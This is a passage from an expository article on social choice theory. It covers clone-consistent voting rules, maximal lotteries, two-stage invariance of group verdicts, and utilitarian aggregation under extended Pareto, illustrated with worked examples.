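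*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference in an example with twelve voters. A₁ and A₂ are clones, and the ballots are as follows.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A₁, A₂, B, C |
| 2 | A₂, A₁, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A₂, A₁ |
| 3 | C, A₂, A₁, B |

Under instant runoff, A₂ drops out first, its ballots pass to A₁, and A₁ wins. The A family would also have won with a single candidate, so adding a clone did not make it lose. But nine of the twelve voters prefer A₂ to A₁, so instant runoff fails composition consistency even though it is independent of clones.

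A composition-consistent rule can also always elect the Condorcet winner. Berker and colleagues find that a variant of Ranked Pairs, a method that accepts majority victories from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle, is composition consistent. They also give a procedure that makes any neutral rule composition consistent. If the original rule always elects the Condorcet winner, so does the modified one.

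Reinforcement is the demand that a non-random rule of this kind cannot meet. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that no non-random rule satisfies both composition consistency and population consistency, the half of reinforcement that requires any option that wins in two separate groups of voters to win when the groups are combined. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, proved that population consistency is incompatible even with independence of clones. Their theorem assumes, among other mild conditions, that one extra voter can always break a tie.

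The proof relies on electorates in which A and B must both win. One is the cycle of ABC, BCA and CAB. In another, half the voters rank ACB and the other half rank BCA. Here B and C are clones, and as a single option they tie with A, so A must be among the winners. A and C are also clones, so B must be a winner by the same reasoning. Brandl and Brandt find six such electorates.

Population consistency makes A and B joint winners in every mixture of the six electorates. With three options, an electorate is described by six proportions, one for each ranking, and only five can vary freely because they add up to 1. The six electorates are spread out enough for their mixtures to fill a solid region of this five-dimensional space. A and B would then tie throughout the region, even where one more ballot should have broken the tie. The theorem doesn't exclude a rule that always declares every option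 tied, but such a rule is useless for making a choice.

### Letting chance decide

Randomising makes all three demands compatible, if we ask for population consistency instead of full reinforcement. A lottery p gives each option X a probability p_X. Let m(X, Y) be the number of voters who prefer X to Y minus the number who prefer Y to X. A lottery is maximal if

$$\sum_X p_X\,m(X,Y)\ge 0\quad\text{for every option }Y.$$

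In other words, if we draw an option from the lottery, its average margin against any fixed opponent is never negative. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in more detail in 1984. A maximal lottery always exists, because the condition describes an optimal strategy in a two-player game in which each player names an option and the head-to-head margin is the payoff.

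If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. In Group 1, where the cycle works like rock, paper, scissors, each option gets 1/3. For the seven voters where the Borda count and Kemeny's rule give different results, A and C get 3/7 each, B gets 1/7 and D gets 0. Against A, C wins by 1 vote with probability 3/7 and B loses by 3 votes with probability 1/7, so the average margin against A is zero.

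Population consistency follows from adding margins. If a lottery's average margin against every opponent is at least zero in two groups, it is at least zero in their union. The eleven voters no longer cause a contradiction because the two groups choose different lotteries, equal chances in Group 1 and A for certain in Group 2. The drawback is that A could have won in either group but has no chance in the combined vote.

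Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. For lotteries, composition consistency means that clones don't change the chances of options outside their family, and that the family's total probability is divided as it would be in a vote among its members alone. The theorem assumes mild conditions, including that ties between lotteries are rare and that any mixture of two acceptable lotteries is acceptable. Brandl and Brandt extend it from proportions of voters to electorates of finite size. Their version requires an unlimited supply of possible options, and they report counterexamples when it is finite.

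Random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, satisfies population consistency and independence of clones but fails the Condorcet condition. In Group 2, it gives C a 40% chance of winning even though A beats every other option.

Maximal lotteries can still fail full reinforcement when there are ties. Three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB give A, B and C equal chances, and so do three voters with the reverse rankings. When the six vote together, every head-to-head contest is tied, so every lottery is maximal, not just the one both groups chose. This can't happen when the combined number of voters is odd, because an odd number of voters always produces a single maximal lottery.

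An obvious objection is that important decisions shouldn't depend on chance. Brandl and colleagues concede that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial. They think lotteries are better suited to small, frequent decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch. They also note that the probabilities can be used as shares of a budget or of time.

Maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, and most real political elections seem to have one. In one simulation that Brandl and colleagues cite, with 15 voters whose preferences were based on positions in a political space, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% with 50. Chance would therefore matter much more in a choice among dozens of proposals than in a typical election.

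### Choosing the rule that agrees with itself

Since no non-random rule meets every demand, one could instead ask which rule is most stable on the ballots at hand. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes Aggregation by Consistency, which repeatedly splits the voters into two random groups, applies each rule under consideration to both groups and compares the two rankings. A pair of options adds 1 to the rule's disagreement if the rankings put it in opposite orders, and 1/2 if it is tied in at least one of them. The method chooses the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

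In one of their examples, equal numbers of voters rank ABC, ACB and BCA. Plurality has an average disagreement of at most 1.3125, while a rule that ranks options by how few last places they receive has at least 1.5. The method therefore picks plurality. This makes sense because the options differ in how many first places they receive but all have the same number of last places.

The candidate rules must treat voters and options equally, or a rule that always gave the same ranking would be chosen. Someone who wants a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one can limit the candidates to rules that do, then use the splits to choose among them.

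No fast general method is known for searching over all scoring rules. Even for one given split, deciding whether some scoring rule makes the two halves agree perfectly is NP-complete. With a short list of easily computed rules, trying a sample of splits is enough, and Berker and colleagues used ten splits in most of their experiments.

They tested the method on 25 US city elections that had used instant runoff. In 21 of them, some rule produced no disagreement across the sampled splits, but that rule varied between elections, and in some elections instant runoff was the least consistent rule. For 119 peer-reviewed proposals for telescope time, ranking by average score produced a disagreement of 0.364, on a scale where 1 means completely reversed rankings. Ranking by highest score gave 0.409, and by lowest score 0.444. Formula One changed its points system in 2003 and 2010, and both changes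 made the season rankings more consistent.

Consistency can also be a sign of accuracy. In simulations where voters made random errors about a true ranking, the rule best suited to the type of error recovered that ranking most accurately and also had the lowest disagreement between halves.

The method itself violates reinforcement, because two groups can both select a rule that their union rejects. Berker and colleagues prove that any anonymous method for choosing rules has this flaw if it meets two of their other conditions: reversing every ballot should reverse the chosen scoring rule, and the method should choose plurality when only first places carry information. They consider the flaw minor, since a rule that suits two sets of ballots separately need not suit them combined.

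A more serious limitation is that the test compares the halves only with each other, not with the whole. Under instant runoff, B wins in both North and South but loses the combined vote. A version of the test that compared only winners would still show perfect agreement on that split.

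## When does combining group verdicts match asking everyone at once?

Two-stage invariance is simplest when the verdicts are numbers. Suppose five people propose spending 1, 1, 2, 8 and 64 thousand dollars on a playground. The three who proposed 1, 1 and 64 first combine their proposals into one figure, which then replaces each of their original proposals. Whether this changes the final figure depends on the rule used to combine proposals.

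| Method | All five at once | Joint figure for 1, 1 and 64 | All five after the group settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.2 | 22 | 15.2 |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, five people give the figures 1, 1, 64, 2 and 8, and the first three then replace their figures with a group verdict. The arithmetic mean stays the same because giving the three people their average leaves the total at 76. The geometric mean also stays the same, because giving them their geometric mean leaves the product at 1,024. With the median, the group's verdict is 1, so the figures become 1, 1, 1, 2 and 8, and the overall median drops from 2 to 1.

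Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo showed in 1930 that every well-behaved rule of this kind is an arithmetic mean in disguise. It transforms each number with some function g, averages the results and then undoes the transformation:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=g^{-1}\left(\frac{g(x_1)+\dots+g(x_n)}{n}\right).$$

The geometric mean is the case where g is the logarithm. All rules of this form work because replacing each of a group's numbers with the group's result leaves the sum of the g values unchanged. Chambers states the theorem for numbers between 0 and 1. A rule has this form, with a continuous and increasing g, exactly when it satisfies two-stage invariance, unanimity, anonymity, continuity and strict monotonicity. Strict monotonicity means that the result rises whenever one person's number rises and nobody's falls. The harder half of the theorem is that no other rule meets all five conditions.

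If strict monotonicity isn't required, other rules also give the same result both ways, such as taking the lowest number, because the lowest of the group minimums is the overall minimum. Chambers also describes a rule that counts votes below 1/4 as 1/4 and votes above 3/4 as 3/4, then takes the average. If all votes are below 1/4 or all are above 3/4, it picks the least extreme vote instead.

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson applied the idea to welfare in 1984. According to Mori, they assumed that people's utilities are comparable and used a counterpart of two-stage invariance, the "population substitution principle", to characterise several utilitarian ways of ranking outcomes. A transformed mean of utilities can also favour the worse off. If the transformation g is the square root, two people with utilities of 4 and 16 count as if they had 9 each, rather than the plain average of 10,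 because the square roots 2 and 4 average 3, and 3 squared is 9.

### Votes for one option

Two-stage invariance becomes much harder to satisfy when the result must be one of a few options. Consider two groups of ten under majority rule. The first votes 9 to 1 for B and the second votes 6 to 4 for B, so both choose B. Three A voters then join each group. If the original ten in each group vote as a bloc, both groups have ten votes for B and three for A, so two-stage invariance requires the same result in both. But in a direct count, B wins in the first group by 9 to 4 and A wins in the second by 7 to 6.

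Chambers proves that this problem is general. When A and B both get votes and no other option does, any anonymous rule that respects unanimity and satisfies two-stage invariance either always gives the same result or gives a different result for each proportion of A votes. There are infinitely many possible proportions, so if the number of options is finite, the result must always be the same, whether the votes split a million to one for A or a million to one for B.

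*Consistent representative democracy* characterises the rules that remain, which Chambers calls partial priority rules. Such a rule starts with a fixed order of the options, which may leave some pairs unranked. It elects the highest option that is at or below every option that received a vote. The order must ensure that there is always exactly one such option.

For example, suppose a town can build a library in the north, in the south or not at all, and that "nothing" is below both sites in the order. A site wins only if everyone votes for it. Otherwise, the town builds nothing. If the order instead ranks all the options from lowest to highest, the lowest option that anyone votes for wins. Chambers interprets these rules as giving each voter a veto over certain options.

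Ignoring group sizes doesn't help. In *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, Bervoets and Merlin (2010) let each district use its own rule, as long as it respects unanimity within the district. The second stage uses only the list of district winners. They prove that if the district map never affects the result, either the same option always wins or every voter can overturn an otherwise unanimous vote. Two voters who favor A give it one district if they form a district together, but two if each forms a separate district. A rule that ignores the map therefore can't depend on how many districts A wins, only on whether it wins any.

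Suppose we require only that a district with a single voter elect that voter's choice. With two options, this weaker condition also allows a strange rule that elects A when the number of A votes is odd and B otherwise, both within districts and among their winners. The nine voters with four A votes elect B under every map, because grouping doesn't change whether the total number of A votes is odd or even. But the rule also elects B in a district of two voters who both choose A.

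### Coming close to majority rule

Allowing shares or odds as results removes the obstacle, because there are then infinitely many possible results. With two options, Chambers shows that a rule with two-stage invariance can come arbitrarily close to majority rule. The rule uses a transformation g that is steep near 0 and 1 and almost flat in between.

With one of the functions from his proof, a 4/9 share of the vote gives A a 0.9% chance of winning, and a 5/9 share gives A a 99.1% chance. In the nine-voter example with districts AAB, AAB and BBB, A's chance is 99.3% in each of the first two districts and 0% in the third. The transformation converts these chances back into vote shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 0, whose weighted average is 4/9. A's final chance is therefore 0.9%, the same as in a direct count, even though A leads in two of the three districts.

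The last fraction of a percent therefore encodes the size of the majority. If the two districts round their reports to 100%, A's final chance jumps to 99.3%. In practice, each district also needs a delegate who will argue for a lottery instead of an option. Chambers suggests sending someone who is indifferent between the two options, but admits that such a politician may be hard to find.

With three or more options, sensible rules no longer allow this approximation. Suppose an option's final share can never fall if every voter gives it at least as large a share as before. Chambers cites a theorem by Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai that the only anonymous rule that respects unanimity is then the plain average, which makes each option's final share the average of the shares voters give it.

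### Rankings of four or more options

Mori's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy two-stage invariance, weak Pareto, anonymity and neutrality together, even if groups report rankings, which contain more information than a single winner. The theorem applies when there are four or more options and no limit on the number of potential voters. Weak Pareto, a very mild form of efficiency, requires that if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking must rank the first above the second.

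The proof treats each complete ranking as a single option that people can vote for. Four options have 75 possible rankings, counting those with ties, so Chambers's theorem for finite sets applies and the rule must be a partial priority rule over rankings. The result can therefore depend only on which rankings occur, not on how many people hold each one.

Now consider three voters. Ann ranks the options ABCD, Ben ranks them CDAB and Cara ranks them BADC. We can group them in two ways.

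If Ann and Ben form a group, their verdict must by symmetry tie A with C and B with D, because swapping A with C and B with D turns Ann's ranking into Ben's and Ben's into Ann's. Both voters prefer A to B, so A and C share the top and B and D share the bottom. This places A above D. Cara also prefers A to D, so weak Pareto requires the final ranking to place A above D.

Suppose instead that Ben and Cara form a group, and that opposite rankings produce a complete tie. Ben's and Cara's rankings are exact opposites, so their group's verdict is a complete tie, which is then combined with Ann's ranking. Ann's ranking and its opposite also produce a complete tie, and adding another copy of Ann's ranking doesn't change this, because the number of copies is irrelevant. Ann's ranking combined with a complete tie must therefore give a complete tie. The final ranking puts A level with D, which contradicts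 the other grouping's result.

Symmetry allows two other verdicts for opposite rankings. The two middle options could tie above the two outer options, or the outer two could tie above the middle two. Mori rules out both by finding further regroupings in which two options tie even though everyone prefers the same one of the two.

With three options or fewer, exactly two rules meet the conditions, and with only two options they are the same rule. Mori calls them rank priority rules. One builds the ranking from the top. It puts every option that somebody ranks first in the top tier, then every option that somebody ranks first among those left in the next tier, and so on. The other builds it from the bottom in the same way.

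These rules are not attractive. If a million people rank ABC and one person ranks CBA, the top-down rule puts A and C first and B last, although a million people prefer B to C. With four options, the rule also fails two-stage invariance. Suppose three voters have the rankings ABDC, ACBD and BACD. In a direct count, A and B tie for first, and C and D tie below them because the first voter prefers D to C. But if the first two voters form a group, they report A first, B and C tied second, and D last. This group ranking omits the first voter's preference for D over C, so the final ranking puts C above D.

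### Preferences that include strength

Rankings leave out how much people care, but switching to expected-utility preferences makes the impossibility arise in more cases. Mori proves that with three or more options, no rule for these preferences can satisfy the same four conditions, and the proof doesn't require an unlimited number of potential voters. With only two options, people can only prefer one, prefer the other or be indifferent, so utilities add nothing to rankings, and the rule that declares a tie whenever people disagree still satisfies all four conditions.

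The proof uses a version of Harsanyi's theorem on adding up utilities. Under weak Pareto, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with no negative weights, unless those utilities cancel out. But the weights can differ between groups. The argument begins with three preferences that form a cycle.

| Preference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Q | 0 | −1 | 1 |
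| S | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If one person holds each preference, symmetry requires all three options to tie. If the people with preferences Q and S form a group, their verdict counts twice, and together with P it must still produce a tie. This is possible only if the verdict is the exact opposite of P, with utilities of −1, 0 and 1. So one person with preference P ties with two people who have the opposite preference, which is already suspicious.

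Next, if we group P with one of its two opponents, A and C tie in the pair's verdict by symmetry. The remaining opponent prefers C to A, but the overall result must still be a tie. That person must therefore have no weight, and the pair's verdict must be a tie among all three options. By symmetry, Q and the opposite of Q also produce a three-way tie.

Finally, take one person with preference Q, one with the opposite of Q and one with the opposite of P. If the first two form a group, their verdict is a tie, and the overall result is the same three-way tie as before. If the last two form a group instead, their verdict is S, by the same argument that showed Q and S combine to give the opposite of P. The overall result must be the same as for one Q and two copies of S. But Q and S both rank C above A, so weak Pareto rules out a tie.

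Mori proves that strong Pareto, a stronger efficiency condition, is incompatible with two-stage invariance for expected-utility preferences over three or more options, even without anonymity or neutrality. Strong Pareto requires the group to prefer X to Y if at least one person does and nobody prefers Y to X, and to be indifferent between them if everyone is indifferent.

Suppose Ann cares only about getting A, Ben cares only about getting B, and Cara is indifferent to everything. Suppose also that Ann and Ben's joint preference, r, gives A and B a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. Under Strong Pareto, an indifferent person can't change a verdict, so the joint preference of all three must also be r.

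But Cara could form a group with Ann. Their verdict is Ann's preference, which then counts twice. Grouping one of these two votes with Ben's gives r, so the population has two votes for r and one for Ann's preference, and its verdict must again be r. Under r, a 50% chance of A is as good as a 50% chance of B, with C as the alternative in both cases, but Ann prefers the chance of A. Strong Pareto requires the population to prefer it too, so its verdict can't be r. If r weighs A and B unequally, other odds give the same contradiction.

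With two options, strong Pareto leaves only rules that favour one of them. The favoured option wins if even one person prefers it, and the other wins only if somebody prefers it and nobody objects. Mori suggests thinking of the favoured option as the status quo.

### How a verdict loses strength

These failures occur because a verdict that replaces the members' votes counts at full strength, however weak or divided the support behind it was. The Borda count shows this with four options and the same three people. Ann ranks A first and is indifferent among the rest, Ben does the same with B, and Cara is indifferent among all four. To allow for ties, Mori gives each option one point for every option, including itself, that a voter ranks no higher than it.

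| Ballots | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Direct total | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Total if Ann and Cara form a group | 11 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

In a direct count, A and B tie. Suppose Ann forms a group with Cara, who has no preference. Their combined scores put A one point ahead of the other options, so the group's verdict matches Ann's ranking. Counting both members as holding that ranking doubles Ann's influence, so the group's lead for A grows to two points and A beats B. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adds the results, fails for a similar reason.

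### What restores stability

One remedy is for delegates to report point totals instead of rankings. Ann and Cara's delegate would report 8, 7, 7 and 7. Adding Ben's 3, 4, 3 and 3 gives 11, 11, 10 and 10, the same as a direct count. This works for every scoring rule and every way of grouping the voters. The drawback is that the delegates have nothing to decide, because they only add up the totals. If one of them bargained or changed position, the result would no longer match the direct count.

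How much information each group must report also depends on the voting rule. With ten options, a scoring rule needs ten totals from each group. Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries use head-to-head margins, so they need 45 numbers from each group. For instant runoff, groups could report how many voters submitted each ranking, but ten options have more than 3.6 million possible rankings without ties.

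Putting everyone's utilities on a common scale also restores stability. Each group can then report its average utility for every option, and the average of these reports, weighted by group size, equals the average over all individuals. A divided group reports small differences between the options, and an indifferent group reports none. But expected-utility preferences don't provide a common scale, so someone has to choose one, and that choice can determine the outcome.

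A third approach gives up equal treatment of voters and lets the highest-ranked voter present decide. This rule satisfies two-stage invariance as well as reinforcement. As Mori points out, that person also determines the verdict of their own group. The rule satisfies weak Pareto and treats all options alike, but it ignores everyone else's preferences. Another rule treats voters equally by ranking the possible preferences in advance and adopting the highest-ranked one that anyone holds. It favours some options over others, and a single person can still decide the outcome.

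Under random dictatorship, one voter is drawn at random to decide, and every voter is equally likely to be drawn. The draw can also take place in two steps, first choosing a group and then one of its members. Each of n people still has a 1/n chance of deciding under any grouping, provided that a group's chance of being drawn is proportional to its size and its members are equally likely to be chosen. For the nine voters, A wins with probability 4/9 under every map.

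A drawback of random dictatorship is that a minority's choice can win by luck. Here, B has majority support but loses 44% of the time. If half the population puts A first and the other half puts B first, a compromise that everyone ranks a close second can never win.

### Groups with nothing in common

Random dictatorship also doesn't specify what should happen if the selected person likes several options equally. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies this problem in a model where each voter either likes or dislikes each option. The outcome is a mixture of options, which can represent probabilities, shares of time or shares of a budget. A voter's utility is the total share of the options they like.

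The Nash product rule, the conditional utilitarian rule and random priority all satisfy a limited form of two-stage invariance. The Nash product rule chooses the mixture that maximises the product of everyone's utilities. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, each of n voters controls a share of 1/n and gives it to whichever option they like has the most support from other voters, dividing it equally if there is a tie. Random priority puts the voters in a random order, and each in turn removes every remaining option they dislike, unless that would leave none.

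The limited form, called decentralisation, applies to polarised populations, where the voters and options fall into matching groups and each voter likes only options from their own group. It requires that a voter's utility not depend on other groups' preferences among their own options. Under all three rules, the overall result then combines the mixtures that each group would choose by itself, weighted by each group's share of the population.

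For the Nash product rule, this follows from a short calculation. Suppose group k has n_k members and its options receive a total share of λ_k. Each member's utility is then λ_k multiplied by what they would get if their group decided alone. The shares therefore contribute

$$\lambda_1^{n_1}\lambda_2^{n_2}\cdots\lambda_K^{n_K}$$

to the product, which is largest when λ_k = n_k/n. Within its share, each group maximises the product of its own members' utilities, just as it would alone. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the voters in each group spend all their shares on that group's options, so the result is immediate.

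Other familiar rules fail even this test. Suppose one voter likes only A, and another group has two voters, one who likes only B and one who likes only C. A rule that maximises total utility and breaks ties evenly gives each option 1/3. So does an egalitarian rule, which makes the worst-off voter as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. If both voters in the second group instead like only B, A's share falls to 0 under the first rule and rises to 1/2 under the egalitarian rule, so a change within the second group affects the first voter.

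The three rules that pass have different drawbacks. The Nash product rule is efficient, meaning that no other mixture would make someone better off without making anyone worse off, but voters can sometimes gain by misreporting what they like. Under the other two, nobody gains by misreporting, but the result can be inefficient. Random priority is also hard to compute exactly, and Aziz and colleagues left it out of their experiments with 15 and 20 voters because it became too slow.

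Decentralisation does not extend to groups that share a liked option. Suppose Ann likes A and B, Ben likes only A, and Cara and Dan like only B. If Ann and Ben form one group and Cara and Dan another, all three rules choose A in the first group and B in the second, so combining the verdicts gives each option 1/2. When all four vote together, B gets 2/3 under the Nash product rule and random priority, and 3/4 under the conditional utilitarian rule. The results differ because Ann would have been equally happy with B, but her group's verdict doesn't include that information.

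## Does adding up utilities solve the problem?

Adding up utilities is stable under regrouping once everyone's utility has a fixed unit, but expected-utility preferences don't supply one. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding. Suppose every member of a group has expected-utility preferences, the group has them too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, the group's utility function must then have the form

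$$u=\sum_i a_i u_i+b .$$

The constant b has no effect on choices. Under strong Pareto, we can take all the weights aᵢ to be positive.

The proof starts with the list of utilities that each lottery gives the members. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and the group's utility is halfway between its own utilities for them. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. The group's utility therefore changes at a constant rate along every straight line between lists, and only a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant does that.

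If each person keeps the same weight in every group, adding the group totals gives the same result as adding everyone's weighted utilities directly. But Harsanyi's theorem concerns one group at a time and doesn't connect the weights in one group with those in another.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights when they act as a pair. Their totals are 1, 1 and 1.2, so the pair prefers z to y. In the group of three, suppose Ben has three times the weight of each other member. The totals are then 2, 3 and 2.4, so the group prefers y to z. Harsanyi's conditions hold in both groups, because Ben prefers y to z. Yet adding Cara, who is indifferent between y and z, has reversed the pair's preference.

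### One weight for each person

The extended Pareto condition excludes such reversals. If two groups with no members in common both find x at least as good as y, their union must too, and if either group strictly prefers x, so must the union. When each group is a single person, this is the ordinary Pareto condition. For larger groups, it applies the idea of reinforcement to every pair of lotteries. *Coalition preferences with individual prospects* (Baucells and Samet, 2018) traces the condition to a 1974 work by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik.

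Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, work out what this implies when there are two lotteries that everyone ranks the same way. They scale every utility function so that the better of the two is worth exactly 1 more than the other. Extended Pareto then holds if and only if the utility function of a union is a weighted average of its two parts, with some weight on each. If people's preferences are varied enough, there must be a single positive weight wᵢ for each person such that every group A has the utility function

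$$u_A=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}w_i u_i}{\sum_{i\in A}w_i}.$$

Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, give a geometric argument for three people. They treat each utility function as a point whose coordinates are the utilities of the options. The point for Ann and Ben as a pair lies on the line between their individual points, and likewise for Ben and Cara. The point for all three must lie both on the line from the Ann-Ben point to Cara's point and on the line from Ann's point to the Ben-Cara point. Those lines cross only once, so the agreements of these two pairs determine the preferences of the whole group, and then those of Ann and Cara as a pair.

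The argument fails if the three points lie on one line. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi give an example in which three people differ only in a single number, which is 0 for the first, 1/2 for the second and 1 for the third. The first and second settle on 1/4, the second and third on 3/4, the first and third on 3/8, and all three on 7/16. Each result lies strictly between the results of its parts, so extended Pareto holds. But no single set of weights fits, because 1/4 and 3/4 require equal weights for everyone, while 3/8 requires the first person to have 5/3 of the third person's weight.

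When weights exist, they work like currency exchange rates. In *Multiperson utility* (Baucells and Shapley, 2008), extended Pareto imposes a "no arbitrage" condition on comparisons between people. If 2 units of Ann's utility count as much as 1 of Ben's, and 3 of Ben's count as much as 1 of Cara's, then 6 of Ann's must count as much as 1 of Cara's. For n people, n − 1 agreements between pairs are enough to fix every group's preferences, provided they link everyone. With ten people, nine agreements fix the preferences of all 1,013 possible groups of two or more.

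A pair can reach such an agreement by discussing one outcome. In an example from Baucells and Sarin, two people both assign utility 0 to $0 and 1 to $1,000. The first assigns 0.2 to $200 and 0.5 to $500, and the second assigns 0.4 and 0.75. If they agree on a joint utility of 0.55 for $500, the first person has a weight of 0.8, and their joint utility for $200 must be 0.24. If they chose 0.32 instead, they would jointly prefer a lottery with a 75% chance of $200 and a 12% chance of $1,000 to a 60% chance of $500, even though each of them individually prefers the 60% chance of $500.

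Larger groups can also supply the links. Baucells and Samet prove that overlapping groups suffice if, for each person, there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. In a group of seven people, for instance, the complete preferences of the subgroups {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5, 6} and {4, 7} determine the preferences of the whole group.

The strict half of extended Pareto prevents a rule from ignoring anyone. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi find that without it, a rule can sort people into ranks and average only the highest-ranked members present. If everyone has a different rank, this is the rule that lets the highest-ranked voter decide.

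These weights may still depend on what people prefer. In *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (1995 working paper, published 1998), Dhillon proposed a theorem that, under extended Pareto, a person's weight can depend on their own preferences but not on anyone else's. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, showed that the theorem fails as stated. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi repair it by applying extended Pareto directly to groups of every size and assuming that everyone prefers one particular lottery to another. Their version requires at least four people and four options.

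### Rescaling people and rescaling groups

Relative utilitarianism fixes the weights by rescaling each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. Dhillon derives it by combining extended Pareto with anonymity and a condition about redundant options. An option is redundant if everyone finds it as good as some lottery over the remaining options, and removing it must not change how the group ranks the rest. Roughly speaking, if we ignore a person's redundant options, only the distance between the best and the worst remains, so the weight can depend only on that distance. Börgers and Choo's counterexample affects a step in this derivation, but Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule differently. They weaken the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of combining rankings, and show that only relative utilitarianism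 meets the weaker versions.

Ann, Ben and Cara's utilities already run from 0 to 1. Adding them gives 2 for x, 1 for y and 1.2 for z, so x wins. If Ann and Ben first form a group, their utilities add up to 1, 1 and 1.2. Rescaling these totals to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0 and 1. Counting the rescaled utilities twice, once for each member, and adding Cara's gives 1, 0 and 2, so z wins.

Other pairs produce different distortions.

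| Group formed first | Effective weights of Ann, Ben and Cara | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Ann and Ben | 10, 10, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann and Cara | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Ben and Cara | 1, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |

All three sets of totals are weighted sums, so each satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, but their weights differ. If a group has n members and its summed utilities span a distance r from lowest to highest, rescaling multiplies its members' weights by n/r. Ann's and Ben's utilities mostly cancel out, so their sum spans only 0.2 and their weights grow tenfold. Ann and Cara share a best and a worst option, so their sum already spans 2 and their weights stay the same. Since r never exceeds n, rescaling never reduces a group's weight, and it increases the weight of the most divided groups the most.

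Not every member has to benefit. When z wins instead of x, Ben's utility rises from 0 to 0.6, but Ann's falls from 1 to 0.6, so she would have done better if the pair had never formed.

Rescaling each person's utilities once, and never rescaling a group's, solves the problem. Ann and Ben's delegate can report 1, 1 and 1.2, which gives the right totals when we add Cara's utilities. The delegate can also report the pair's preferences and the number 0.2, the difference between the pair's highest and lowest totals. Multiplying the pair's rescaled utilities of 0, 0 and 1 by 0.2 and adding Cara's gives 1, 0 and 0.2, so x leads by the same margins as in the direct count. A group therefore needs to report only one number in addition to its expected-utility preferences.

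Even that number is unnecessary if everyone agrees on a benchmark. Suppose everyone prefers $1,000 to nothing, and we scale each person's utility so that the difference between the two is 1. The difference is then also 1 in any group's average utility, so rescaling the group the same way changes nothing, and the two-stage result matches the direct one. This doesn't contradict Mori's impossibility theorem, which covers every combination of preferences, including those of people who prefer nothing to $1,000 or don't care either way.

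But the benchmark gives some people too much influence. A rich person might care little about $1,000 and a great deal about everything else, and scaling up the small difference $1,000 makes to their utility also scales up all their other preferences. As that difference approaches zero, their influence grows without limit.

### Whose units, and what do they measure?

Relative utilitarianism assumes that the distance from best to worst counts equally for everyone. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example credited to Pearce to show that the result can depend on which options we include. Under option x, four kindergarten children each get 1,001 toys and a fifth child dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child is cured. If we rescale utilities over just these two options, x wins by 4 to 1. If we also include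 possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy adds very little to their rescaled utilities, and y wins.

Peitler and Schlag derive both versions of relative utilitarianism from conditions close to Arrow's. Rescaling over the feasible options lets the group ignore preferences about anything it can't choose. Rescaling over all possible options keeps the ranking of x and y the same when another option becomes unavailable. In a two-stage procedure, either version works only if all the groups rescale over the same set of options. A district that rescaled over its own shortlist would report totals in different units from other districts.

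Many economists reject comparisons of this kind between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them and draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest noticeable increase in happiness as a unit. Dhillon doesn't assume comparisons initially, but they enter through anonymity, which rules out different scales for different people. Karni and Weymark (2024) make the judgement explicit by requiring the group to be indifferent when only two people care about a choice and their preferences are opposite and equally strong. Together with Harsanyi's conditions, this requirement leads to relative utilitarianism without any condition linking one set of preferences to another.

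None of these approaches derives a natural unit from the preferences themselves. Stability doesn't require one, since any fixed set of weights gives the same result under every grouping. But extended Pareto leaves almost entirely open whether the weights are fair.

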